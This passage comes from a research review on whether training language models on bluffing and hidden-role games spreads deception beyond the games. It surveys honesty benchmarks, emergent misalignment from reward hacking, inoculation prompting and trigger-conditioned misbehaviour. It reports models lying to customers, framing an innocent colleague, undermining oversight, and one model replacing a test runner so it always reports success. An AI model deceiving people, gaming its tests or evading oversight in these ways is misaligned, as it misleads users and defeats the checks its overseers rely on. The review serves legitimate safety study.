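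If play does teach general operations, some of them could be tactics. To decide whether to bluff, a player estimates what the opponent believes and how the opponent will act on it. A model could apply the same operation wherever it would benefit from someone's false belief. Math tests would hardly reveal this, because solving a math problem doesn't involve influencing anyone's beliefs. If the operation does transfer, a model trained on poker should mislead others more often, or more successfully, than one trained on tic-tac-toe.

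If training mainly brings out existing abilities, a model doesn't need a game to learn how to deceive, because its pretraining text already contains many examples of bluffing and lying. The game might instead change when the model uses deception. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) represents reinforcement learning mathematically as a change in the weights of strategies that the model shares across prompts. On that assumption, rewarding concealment in a game would also make concealment more likely outside the game.

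Krishnamurthy and colleagues' results suggest a narrower effect. Their model learned which method suited each kind of problem, so a model rewarded for bluffing at poker might bluff only at poker. However, their two kinds of problem were easy to tell apart. A model might not distinguish as clearly between a trading game and a real negotiation, and could then bluff in the situations where honesty matters most.

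If the gains come mainly from format, the choice of game should make little difference to honesty. Models trained on poker and on tic-tac-toe would both learn to finish their reasoning and give a readable answer, and neither would become more inclined to mislead. A model that used to ramble or break off might still lie more successfully, because it had become better at completing its answers.

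## Whether transfer of skill implies transfer of deceptive tactics

Solly bluffs more often than expert human players, but it poses no danger to anyone outside its game. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Reasoning*) trained the program by self-play on Liar's Poker, in which each player holds a private set of digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all the hands. A player whose bid everyone else has challenged can switch once to a new bid, which may rescue a weak hand or make the earlier bid look like a bluff. In games with two experts, Solly rebid in about 33% of hands, compared with about 8% for each human. Its neural network takes in a description of the game and outputs only a probability for each possible bid and for a challenge, so it can mislead people only about its digits.

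Cicero, the Diplomacy program, wrote its messages in English, but it too played only one game. Adapting it to another kind of negotiation, such as haggling over a car, would have required rebuilding much of it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes how Cicero drafted several messages and rejected any that would have revealed a hostile plan to the player receiving them. It played 40 games against 82 people this way, although its developers had trained it on truthful messages and wanted it to be largely honest.

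A general language model is not confined to one game. In Liu and colleagues' training, the *weights* (the model's internal numbers) that produce a bluff also produce the answers on mathematics tests, and would produce replies to customers if the model were deployed. Reasoning can transfer from poker to algebra only because the same model does both, so nothing obvious prevents bluffing from transferring too.

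### The argument for transfer

The concern about deceptive tactics can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training a general model on games changes its behaviour outside them.
2. In many of these games, the training reinforces deceptive tactics along with reasoning.
3. Nothing in the reward separates the two.
4. Therefore, the deceptive tactics should spread outside the games too.

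There is good evidence that training on games changes performance elsewhere, though much of the change may be in how models present their answers and use reasoning they already had. One result seems to bear directly on deception. Liu and colleagues tested their models on Truth and Deception, a game not used in training, in which one player tries to make the other believe a false statement. Qwen3-4B-Base won 49.6% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash before training and 84.0% after training on all three training games.

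Most of that gain didn't require practice at deceiving. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe won 79.9%, and an instruction-following model with no training on games won 75.5%. The model trained only on poker won 81.6% and the one trained only on negotiation won 82.8%, leads too small to show that bluffing helped. Liu and colleagues also report only one win rate for each model, so success at deceiving can't be separated from success at seeing through deception.

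How far training reinforces deception depends on the game and on the player's role. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang and colleagues trained models on six hidden-role games. The reward was 1 if the model's side achieved its aim and 0 otherwise. Innocent players could earn the reward by exposing the adversaries, while adversaries could earn it by misleading the group. The researchers rotated the model through the roles where the rules allowed, so the same training rewarded both deceiving and catching deceivers.

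Self-play can also reward candour. In Werewolves, villagers win by pooling what they know, and He and colleagues found that Seers revealed their inspections 63% of the time after reinforcement learning, up from 35% before. A model that learned from both sides of this game would have practised openness as well as concealment.

Some models may never learn deceptive tactics well enough to transfer them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the average reward in Werewolf peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. When the researchers rewarded narrower skills instead, models learned to read other players more readily than they learned to influence them. One model's accuracy at working out who was on which side in Avalon, another hidden-role game, rose from about 55% to 78%. Such a model might become better at detecting deception in other settings. However, He and colleagues did get large gains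 from rewarding only wins, so this doubt doesn't apply to every training method.

The premise about the reward has the most support. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn from their own experience, names persuasion and deception as safety concerns in language games and argues that win-loss objectives alone can't control them. But a win-loss reward favours deception only where deceiving wins more often.

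### The missing step

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs a further assumption, which is that tactics reinforced together also spread together. The mathematics of a single update shows why they might not. Suppose a model writes response y in game situation s, with advantage A. Let g(y, s) stand for ∇ log π(y | s), the direction of change in the weights that makes this response more likely. A simple update moves the weights by ηA · g(y, s), where η is a small step size. For another response y′ in another situation s′, such as a reply to a customer, the logarithm of the probability then changes by approximately

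Δ log π(y′ | s′) ≈ ηA [g(y, s) · g(y′, s′)].

The product in brackets measures the overlap between the two responses. It is large when they depend on the same weights in the same way, and close to zero when they have little in common. When it is negative, reinforcing one response makes the other rarer. The reward affects only A, which determines how strongly an update reinforces a bluff, but not which other behaviour changes with it.

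Splitting a poker decision into cases probably overlaps a good deal with splitting an equation into cases. Bluffing with a Jack probably overlaps very little with solving an equation, but it might overlap with falsely telling a car dealer that somebody else has offered a lower price. The training studies don't report measurements of these overlaps, so it is plausible but not established that deceptive tactics spread beyond the game.

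### Reasons the tactics might stay in the games

Even reasoning seems to transfer selectively. Liu and colleagues' model calculated expected values in most of its poker games but in only about a quarter of its mathematics solutions. Case-by-case analysis helps with mathematics and misdirection does not, so one might expect only the analysis to transfer.

This reasoning is flawed because a mathematics test doesn't measure deception. A model that had become much more likely to deceive could get the same score. Mathematics also couldn't have filtered out the habit during training, because the self-play contained no mathematics.

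He and colleagues provide better evidence of selective transfer. They tested their main model against an opponent it hadn't met in training. Reinforcement learning raised its win rate from 40.8% to 57.2% when it played for the majority side, which has to find the hidden players. Its win rate for the hidden side stayed at 37.5%, even though it had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against the training opponent. He and colleagues conclude that the deception the model learned was adapted to the training opponent. This is some reassurance that skill at deception may not transfer, but not that the tendency to deceive won't, since a model can keep trying tactics that no longer work.

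A model might also learn to deceive only when the prompt describes a game. Feng and colleagues note that reasoning can fail to transfer for a similar reason, because patterns learned in a game can remain tied to the game's terms. Models can learn conditional deception. Starace and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024.

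However, those models saw examples of both conditions, so they learned to distinguish them. Pure self-play contains only games, so it never shows the model a situation in which it should stop bluffing. Cheng and colleagues mixed ordinary instructions into their training, and Lyu and colleagues mixed in mathematics problems, which might help a model tell the two apart. Without such a contrast, even narrow training can have wide effects. Starace and colleagues also discuss work by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws then misbehaved on unrelated subjects.

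Some real tasks also closely resemble games. If a company asks a model to buy steel as cheaply as possible from a supplier with a private minimum price, the task has much the same structure as Simple Negotiation. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studies agents that compete in bidding scenarios and revise their strategies as they go, and describes how competition makes deceptive strategies emerge, intensify and become stable. A model that bluffed only in game-like situations could therefore still bluff in commercial ones, where the bluff might cost somebody money.

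In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that deception arises from a combination of incentive, capability and a trigger in the situation. Training on games can provide the incentive and the capability, since games sometimes reward deception and give the model plenty of practice at it. The trigger is present in a negotiation but not in an algebra problem, so if their account is right, a model could look unchanged on every academic test and still behave differently when negotiating.

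A bet in poker doesn't assert anything, which is another reason to doubt that deceptive tactics transfer with the skill. Both players know that the bet might be a bluff, and the bettor never says "I have the King". Learning to bluff with a Jack therefore doesn't amount to learning to make false statements.

Whether a bluff counts as deception depends on the definition. Chen and colleagues call a signal deceptive if it leads someone to form a belief that differs from the sender's own and to act reasonably on that belief in a way that benefits the sender. A bet with the Jack meets this definition when it persuades a player with the Queen to fold. Starace and colleagues' definition doesn't require a false statement either, and they count Solly's misleading bids as deception.

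A definition doesn't settle whether the tactic will spread, though. More importantly, hidden-role games directly reward false statements, such as a werewolf's claim to be the Seer, so the tactic could transfer without first having to generalize from moves to statements. The objection is therefore somewhat reassuring about Kuhn Poker, but not about Werewolves.

### How researchers have judged the risk

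In 2024, Cheng and colleagues warned about cheating and bluffing. They thought games like Adversarial Taboo gave models great potential to develop harmful tricks of language. They considered safety work urgent partly because they expected self-play to take language models beyond human ability, as it had with Go programs. However, they did not test honesty and measured only reasoning, general knowledge and success at the game.

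Liu and colleagues don't mention deception among the limitations of their work. They discuss *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without learning the intended skill, for instance by exploiting a bug in the game. A developer who looked only for such exploits would miss bluffing, which the rules allow.

Some researchers consider the risk acceptable as long as the deception stays in the game. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a role called the Jester, which rewards a model for deceiving the other players, and has models write down lessons from their games. The paper says this doesn't encourage deception in the real world, and argues that deceptive behaviour must be brought out before anyone can measure or reduce it. But it also reports that one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, accumulated sophisticated deceptive strategies in its notes, and acknowledges that the same procedure could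 produce deceptive prompts for use outside games.

In the most systematic assessment, Starace and colleagues propose four risk levels for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. They score each project from 1 to 4 on five features: which ethical principles it could violate, how severe the harm could be, whether the harm can be undone, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The highest score sets the project's level, so low scores on other features can't offset a serious danger in one.

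Solly scores 1 on all five. So does a program by Aitchison and colleagues that plays a hidden-role game by choosing moves unlikely to reveal which side it is on. To deceive anyone, both need conditions that are absent elsewhere, such as a short list of legal moves and a fixed set of players.

Starace and colleagues give a higher rating to games played in free language. They put Cicero at level 2, along with a Werewolf agent by Xu and colleagues that makes false claims about its role. They reason that somebody could use the same methods to train a deceptive agent for another purpose, even if these agents would be of little use outside their games.

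None of the eight rated projects is a general model trained on games to improve its reasoning. The reasons for the low ratings don't fit such a model well, because it is meant to work outside the game and needs no rebuilding to do so. A project reaches level 3 if a deceptive mechanism transfers directly and at scale, or if deceptive behaviour may emerge unpredictably. A model trained on Werewolves would belong there if its deceptive tactics transferred beyond the game, and perhaps at level 2 if they didn't. The classification can't establish whether the tactics transfer, because assigning the level requires knowing that already.

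### Four predictions

The arguments lead to four different expectations about how honest a model will be after training on games that reward deception. The table lists each expectation with a reason for it and the result that would support it.

| Prediction | Why it might happen | What tests would show |
|---|---|---|
| More lying | Training reinforces misleading others as a general habit | More false claims where the model could have been honest |
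| Better lying | The model gets better at judging what others believe, or at writing convincing answers | About as many lies, but more of them succeed |
| A different kind of lying | Games favour tactics that nobody can disprove | Fewer false statements, but more withholding and steering |
| No change | The tactics remain tied to game prompts | The same honesty as a similar model trained without deceptive games |

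More than one of the first three could come true at once, so a test needs to measure them separately.

A good test of these predictions would compare two copies of the same model, one trained on tic-tac-toe and the other on poker or a hidden-role game, for the same length of time. Comparing one model before and after training isn't enough, because learning to finish its answers could by itself make the model's lies more convincing.

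A change in the kind of deception is the easiest to miss, because a researcher who counted only false statements would see fewer of them and might conclude that the model had become more honest. Starace et al. built an agent to mislead other language models in a text-based role-playing game. In 95.8% of its successful deceptions, the agent used misdirection rather than fabrication, so checking its statements against the facts would have caught very few of them. He et al. found a change of this kind both in their games and in a test outside them, and they recommend monitoring how deceptive behaviour changes in both settings.

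Finding no change in deception is convincing only if the test could have detected one. The model must know the truth and have something to gain by misleading someone, as in KnownLieBench. The test must also include enough cases. With KnownLieBench's 112 cases, a rise in the lying rate from 10% to 15% would mean about 17 lies instead of 11, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

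## Tests of honesty after training on games

Training on hidden-role games seems to change how a model deceives more than how often it does so. The main evidence comes from He and colleagues, who trained a model on such games in 2026 and then tested it in ordinary conversations where it had a reason to hide bad news. It told fewer outright lies than before training and gave more evasive answers.

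### Training one player at a time

He and colleagues did most of their work with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. They first trained it to imitate the winners' turns in games of Werewolves, Undercover and Insider. The examples came from the 292 games that GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-3-27B won against a range of other models. The winners had played on both sides, so the examples included successful deception and detection.

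In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the model controlled a single player, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the opposing team. For each update, the researchers set up 36 deals and played each one eight times with the same roles and seating. Each game's advantage was the number of standard deviations its result fell above or below the average of the eight. If the model won two of the eight, each win had an advantage of about +1.7 and each loss about −0.6. Training therefore gave the strongest reinforcement to tactics that won deals the model usually lost. When the model played a werewolf, such a tactic could easily be a new way of misleading the village.

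The researchers then tested the model in 720 games against Gemma-3-27B, with the model controlling a whole team. On the three training games, its win rate was 33% before training, 57% after imitation and 81% after 180 updates of reinforcement learning. On three held-out games, it was 39%, 40% and 54%, so imitation alone barely helped in unfamiliar games.

The gain on the held-out games is less secure than the gain on the training games. The 54% win rate on the held-out games was the main run's peak, and it had fallen to 45% by 240 updates. When the researchers repeated the training, the win rate on the training games again reached 81%, but on the held-out games it peaked at 51% after 60 updates and fell to 38% by 180. Ten further runs, with half as many games per update, averaged 46% on the held-out games.

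After 40 updates, self-play had raised the model's win rate on the training games to 69%, matching single-player training at that stage, even though the model had never played against Gemma-3-27B. Its win rate on the held-out games was only 43%. Self-play training eventually broke down, and it broke down again when the researchers restarted it. Training was stable when the model controlled a whole team against Gemma-3-27B, and the model won 80% of the training games but only about 47% of the held-out ones.

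The honesty results therefore come from a model that trained against a fixed opponent, and self-play might leave different habits.

### Fewer falsehoods and more framing

To measure deception in the games, He and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, label the players' public speeches. They told it each player's role, but not who won or how much training the model playing the game had received. It had to support each label with a quotation, and the researchers discarded the few labels whose quotations didn't match the speech. A villager's honest but mistaken accusation didn't count as framing. When the researchers checked 40 labels by hand, they agreed with all 16 that concerned framing or white lies.

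The table gives the share of the hidden side's speeches that received each label.

| Label | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing a known innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Stating a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| White lie | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

The three rows add up to 44%, 45%, 48% and 50%. These totals are rough, because one speech can have several labels, but they support the researchers' conclusion that training changed the form of the deception more than the amount.

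The figures showing a decline in falsehoods leave out Undercover, where hidden players often describe the other side's word as if it were their own. After 180 updates, they did this in half of their speeches. The researchers give no earlier figure for comparison, so falsehoods may not have become rarer across all the games.

A game of Chameleon shows how the trained model can frame another player. The model was playing the Chameleon, who didn't know the secret word. The citizens' clues included "wool", "fiber" and "soft", but a citizen named Laura said "south". The model repeated "wool". After another citizen called Laura's clue an outlier, the model repeated the accusation nearly word for word. All five players, including Laura, voted for her, and the model won.

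After imitation, 2% of the hidden side's speeches closely copied an opponent's. The share rose to 45% after 120 updates and fell to 3% by the 240th. Testing the model only once could therefore mislead a researcher about the tactics it had learned.

Framing became more common between 180 and 240 updates, but the hidden side's win rate against Gemma-3-27B fell from 74% to 64%. Reinforcement learning had brought the hidden side no gain against Qwen3.8-27B, the opponent it hadn't met in training.

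Imitation had raised the hidden side's win rate against that unfamiliar opponent from 26.7% to 37.5%, where it then stayed. The gain could come from more coherent speech rather than from deceptive skill that carries over to new opponents. Imitation also reduced the share of incoherent speeches from 17% to 5%, and a player who makes sense is likely to do better with or without deception.

The researchers also entered the model in a tournament of 17 competitive games against nine other models. Reinforcement learning raised its overall rating, mainly because it played hidden-role games better. Its rating in the bluffing games didn't change significantly. If the model had acquired a general skill at deceiving, one would expect that rating to have risen too.

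All of these opponents were language models, and people might respond differently. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang and colleagues had human observers assess models trained to read and influence other players. The observers judged the trained behaviour more persuasive and strategically competent, but persuasiveness also helps honest players, so this result doesn't show that the models became more deceptive.

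### Assistants with bad news to hide

To test honesty outside the games, He and colleagues used the benchmark from *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which gives an assistant a task that conflicts with telling the truth. The assistant receives a goal, such as selling a product, and a fact that gets in the way, such as a known fault. Its instructions include the information that the other person doesn't know the fact, along with a reason to lie and a reason not to. A second model plays the other person, who wants a clear answer. The 60 scenarios involve personal gain, public image or sparing somebody's feelings.

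In one scenario, an assistant must persuade tenants to renew their leases even though noisy building work is planned. When a tenant who disliked noise asked about it, GPT-4o disclosed the work and offered a discount and flexible terms, and the tenant renewed. It could have mentioned only "some maintenance", which would be concealment, or changed the subject to the building's gym, which would be equivocation. The benchmark counts both as *partial lies*. Denying that any work was planned would be *falsification*.

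A conversation counts as falsification if it contains even one false denial, including one at the end. An assistant that hesitates and then tells the truth counts as truthful. A partial lie therefore means that the person never got a proper answer but wasn't told anything plainly false.

Su and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of three graduate students on 120 conversations. It matched the students' majority verdict 85% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time when the scenario involved someone's feelings. The students also disagreed more with each other in those scenarios.

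All six models in the original tests were truthful in fewer than half of their conversations. When the researchers removed the reason to lie from scenarios about personal gain, GPT-4o's share of truthful conversations rose from 37.5% to 70%. Falsification fell only from 13% to 8%, so most of the improvement came from fewer partial lies.

He and colleagues ran 290 of these conversations at each stage of training. The results were as follows.

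| Verdict | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Falsification | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

The model became more honest after training to imitate the winners of games that reward deception. Before this training, when asked about a bag with a faulty zipper, it replied, "I can confidently say there are no known issues." Afterward, it named the problem more often. Its replies were also about half as long, which gave it fewer chances to say something false.

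He and colleagues suggest that imitation taught the model restraint, since it also became much better at not giving away the secret word in Chameleon. Another possibility is that it picked up habits from its teachers, one of which was GPT-4o. In Su and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o falsified in only 6% of conversations.

Reinforcement learning then had a different effect, mostly replacing the model's false answers with evasive ones. Between the end of imitation training and the 240th update, falsification fell by 15.9 percentage points (95% interval 9.3 to 22.5) and partial lies rose by 18 points. The small fall in truthful answers was well within what chance could produce.

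These figures come from the 240th update, when the model was already getting worse at unfamiliar games. At 180 updates, when it played those games best, falsification was only 6.5 points lower than after imitation. That drop is about the size of the margin of error on the later difference, so it might be due to chance. Partial lies had already risen by 12 points, which is less likely to be chance.

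Some of the partial lies may have been failures to respond, which the original scoring instructions count as partial lies. After reinforcement learning, the model took no action on about 4% of its turns, compared with 0.1% after imitation. If the assistant had five turns in each conversation and missed them at random at that rate, nearly one conversation in five would contain a missed turn, which is about the size of the whole rise in partial lies. A judge probably wouldn't score every missed turn as a partial lie, especially if the assistant answered properly on the next one. Still, a model that has lost some of its ability to produce valid replies could look more evasive than it is.

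Of the four predictions, these results best fit the one that the kind of lying would change, with fewer false statements and more withholding and steering. The games showed a similar shift, from claims that other players could disprove to accusations they couldn't disprove.

The results don't support the prediction of more lying. The share of conversations with either kind of lie was 84.5% for the untrained model, 74% after imitation, 79% after 180 updates and 76% after 240. The results can't show whether the model became better at lying, because the verdicts cover only what the assistant said, not whether the other person believed it.

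The prediction of no change is hard to rule out. The model's behaviour clearly changed, but He and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on games without deception, or only in the honest roles of the same games. The shift could therefore be an effect of the training method, the fixed opponent or the hidden roles. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, for example, might have made the model more evasive too.

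The honesty figures come from one training run of the 4-billion-parameter model, so it is also uncertain how far they apply to other models, including the 1.7- and 32-billion-parameter versions that He and colleagues trained. GPT-6-Luna both played the other person and judged the conversations, so the percentages are comparable only with one another.

Before training, the model falsified in 62% of conversations, so it had plenty of room to improve. Training that shifted it from false answers to evasive ones might lead an honest model to replace truthful answers with evasive ones, or might not affect it at all.

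### Lies that succeed more often

Current models already differ widely in how often they lie. The August 2026 study *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* tested 18 models as customer-service agents on KnownLieBench. When the agents had a business incentive to deny customers what they were owed, but no order to lie, GPT-5.5 never lied and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases. On average, the models lied in about a quarter of cases in this condition and in 69% when the researchers ordered them to lie.

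Among the 11 models that lied most, 18% of lies succeeded with customers who distrusted the agent and 58% with those who trusted it, although the models lied equally often to both. The success rate therefore depended on the listener as much as on the liar, as it did when He and colleagues' hidden players met an unfamiliar opponent.

The study's training experiments suggested that deceptive skill can grow without the tendency to deceive, but they used customer-service conversations, not games. Llama-3.1-8B held many of these conversations, and GPT-5.1 marked which ones contained a lie. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of Llama on conversations with lies and another on conversations without them.

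The copy trained on lies didn't become clearly more inclined to lie. Under the business incentive, it lied in 52% of cases, compared with 47% before training (95% interval for the change: −4 to +13 points). But in conversations with no such incentive, the share of its lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 77%.

The copy trained on conversations without lies improved at lying just as much as the copy trained on conversations with them, reaching 76%. The researchers therefore attribute the gain to training on these conversations in general rather than to the lies in them. Perhaps both copies became more fluent customer-service agents, so customers questioned them less.

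The size of the gain is very uncertain, with an interval from 11 to 63 points for the copy trained on lies. The gain was also measured in conversations where the agent had no incentive to lie, so some of the "lies" may have been mistakes. The knowledge check shows only that the model knows what the customer is owed, and an agent could still be wrong about a fee or a deadline. With the business incentive, customers caught the trained model's lies about as often as before training.

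Another of the experiments is closer to training on games, because it rewarded only the final outcome. Reinforcement learning favoured conversations that ended the way the company wanted, however the agent achieved it. After 50 updates, the lying rate had gone from 51% to 53%, well within the margin of error, and the success of the lies hadn't changed. This is some evidence that rewarding results alone needn't make a model lie more, but the training was short, with fewer than a third as many updates as He and colleagues ran.

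Training towards honesty had a clearer effect. Fine-tuning the model on conversations that ended with the customer getting what they were owed lowered its lying rate from 51% to 40%.

### A deception game and a game with nothing to hide

Liu and colleagues tested deceptive skill more directly with the game Truth and Deception, played against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model trained only on tic-tac-toe, in which players have nothing to conceal, did nearly as well as the one trained only on Simple Negotiation. Its improvement over the untrained model was about nine-tenths as large.

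The remaining difference might still reflect something learned from negotiating. Liu and colleagues also had the models trained on single games play Truth and Deception against each other. The negotiation model won 55.8% of its games, the tic-tac-toe model 48.7% and the poker model 45.4%. If the advantage came from practice at bluffing, the poker model should have done better than the tic-tac-toe model. Of the three training games, only negotiation required players to persuade each other to accept something, which may have been better preparation for a conversational game.

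The rules require one player to mislead the other, so these results measure skill. They don't show whether the models would mislead anyone when free to be honest.

### No joint test of mathematics and honesty

No published study appears to have measured both mathematics and honesty in the same game-trained model. Of the two, He and colleagues tested only honesty, and Liu and colleagues tested only mathematics. It is therefore unknown whether the models that gain most in reasoning also change most in honesty.

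Truth and Deception is a partial substitute because Liu and colleagues also gave the same models reasoning tests. Of the three single-game models, the negotiation model did best at Truth and Deception but had the lowest average on the eight reasoning tests, at 40.0. The tic-tac-toe model averaged 41.3 and the poker model 43.4. Three models with such similar scores aren't enough to establish how reasoning relates to success at this game.

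Both research groups trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Liu and colleagues trained it on tic-tac-toe, poker and negotiation. They report that its average score on the reasoning tests rose by 1.8 points, although the eight individual scores imply a gain of only about 1 point. He and colleagues later saw a much larger change in the model's honesty results, but they used different games and a different training method.

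## Deception taught by reward in other kinds of training

Few experiments have tested game-trained models for honesty, but researchers have often trained models in other settings where cheating or misleading someone earned a reward. Some of those models later behaved badly in situations unrelated to the training, while others only became better at cheating. In some experiments, the difference depended on whether the researchers had told the model during training that the rewarded behavior was allowed, which matters for games because their rules allow bluffing.

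### Cheating that spread

A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims its developers and users wouldn't want, for instance by deceiving them. In *emergent misalignment*, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The best-known case is Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model, which learned by imitating examples, whereas the models trained on games mostly learn from rewards.

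In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same effect from reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on some of the company's own coding tasks, which had loopholes that let a program pass its tests without solving the problem. They described the loopholes in advance, either in the prompt or in artificial documents added to the models' earlier training. The models that learned this reward hacking also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine human oversight.

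Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic's models and coding tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced it at the UK AI Security Institute using open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to hack in most runs, even when the prompt included a description of the loopholes and a request not to use them. But the wider misbehaviour was weak and inconsistent. In the most misaligned of these runs, the average rate of misbehaviour across several tests was between 4% and 6.4%.

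One of those tests has a close parallel in Werewolf. The model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that its role will grow if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It can frame an innocent colleague by inventing a violation. In the same four runs, the models did this between 4% and 27% of the time, and one model that had learned about the loopholes from documents did it 65% of the time. Most of the models framed the colleague more often than versions trained on the same tasks without the loopholes. Training had not rewarded them for accusing anyone, so learning to cheat on code apparently made them more likely to deceive people.

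In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) also reproduced the effect by training Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by copying the expected answers into its code. After only 24 updates, the models that had discovered these hacks used them almost every time. They also scored higher for misalignment, on a combined measure that included deceiving users without being asked to.

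Much of this evidence depends on one blackmail scenario, of a type critics have called unrealistic. When that scenario is excluded, the average misalignment score rose only from 0.265 to 0.298. The two reproductions suggest that the spread is real but often small in open models, which are also the models researchers have trained on games.

In these coding tasks, as in games, a program scores the result and gives a trick the same reward as honest work. But the coding tasks have no opponent to mislead, and a trick defeats their purpose, whereas bluffing is part of poker.

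### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt said that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. The usual explanation is that cheating against its developers' wishes teaches a model to be the sort of assistant that defies them, and that permission prevents this because the model is then only following instructions.

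Jose and Stastny got the same result with two versions of the permission. In one, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. In the other, they asked it to hack whenever it could to help the developers find weaknesses. Models trained with these prompts had misalignment scores close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

If this explanation is right, it is fairly encouraging for training on games. A poker player who bluffs isn't defying anyone, and a werewolf who claims to be the Seer is playing the role the rules assigned. The game's instructions might therefore already work as an inoculation prompt, so a model could become an excellent bluffer without also learning to frame its colleagues.

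Jose and Stastny's other experiments suggest that what spreads depends on what the model already associates with the rewarded behaviour. They trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful and well-intentioned. The model then spoke approvingly of hacking, but when it learned to hack, its misalignment score rose more than usual, from 0.298 to 0.432 excluding the blackmail scenario. The researchers suspect that the documents failed to break the model's existing link between hacking and bad character, and may have strengthened it.

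They had more success creating a new link, using other documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions only by their consequences. A model trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to hack, while learning to hack without them made little difference. Ordinary text probably links bluffing at cards more with skill and fun than with wickedness, which would limit how far the habit spreads beyond poker. Lying to a friend's face in Werewolf may have more mixed associations.

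The evidence for permission is mixed. Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six prompts, some permitting the hacks and some forbidding them, and found no clear benefit from permission. The models that framed a colleague most often had been given permission. With only one run per prompt, chance could explain this or hide a real benefit.

Prompts that permit bad behaviour during training can also leave a problem that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad examples, including obvious lies, under prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training prompts. Even a harmless instruction with a similar form, or one with the opposite meaning, could trigger the misbehaviour.

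Mixing in good examples had a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. That model answered normal questions well, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a format that looked like code.

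This is a reason for caution about relying on ordinary instructions or mathematics mixed into game training to prevent bluffing, because the model might still bluff on any prompt that closely resembles a game. A request to negotiate a price resembles the game Simple Negotiation much more than a fishing trip resembles a poisoned recipe.

Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They found less of this conditional misbehaviour when a model trained on its own responses or when the examples included reasoning, but neither removed it completely. Self-play usually has both features, so the problem may be milder there.

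### Cheating that didn't spread

Two other open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, became frequent reward hackers in 2026 without becoming more broadly misaligned. Researchers trained them with only reinforcement learning and never told them that loopholes existed. The coding tasks were varied, so a single memorised trick wouldn't work on all of them. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and once replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

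This training is closer to self-play than the earlier experiments were, because a model playing poker against itself also has to discover which tricks work and adapt them to the position.

The hacking spread to new tasks, mostly ones similar to the training tasks. But rates of misbehaviour stayed near zero on six tests like those MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. The exception was one test that Kimi sometimes failed, both before and after training. The researchers also talked to the models at length and noticed nothing alarming.

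They then tried to make the problem worse by reversing the permission partway through training, telling GPT-OSS that it must never hack and that doing so would be evil. The model briefly hacked less, then resumed, and still showed almost no wider misbehaviour. If the harm came from knowingly defying the developers, one would expect to see it here.

Both models developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad examples, so they aren't immune to it. The researchers' best guess is that varied training taught the models tricks for particular situations instead of a general disposition to cheat. They also acknowledge that the training may have been too short or too weak, and that it consisted almost entirely of software tasks.

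Other researchers who discussed the result suggested more explanations:

- Earlier safety training may have separated cheating on tests from malice.
- The text that newer models learn from may now describe many coding assistants that cheat but are otherwise harmless, so a model that starts to cheat has a milder character to imitate.
- Anthropic's Claude models may behave more consistently from one situation to another, so a change in one would show up in the rest.
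- The tests may not have looked enough like the training tasks to set off conditional misbehaviour.

One of them added that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking had failed and were never published. The published results may therefore make the effect look more reliable than it is.

For games, the most interesting explanation is that the model learns a collection of tricks. A model trained on poker and negotiation would then learn to bluff in similar situations without becoming generally dishonest.

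### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

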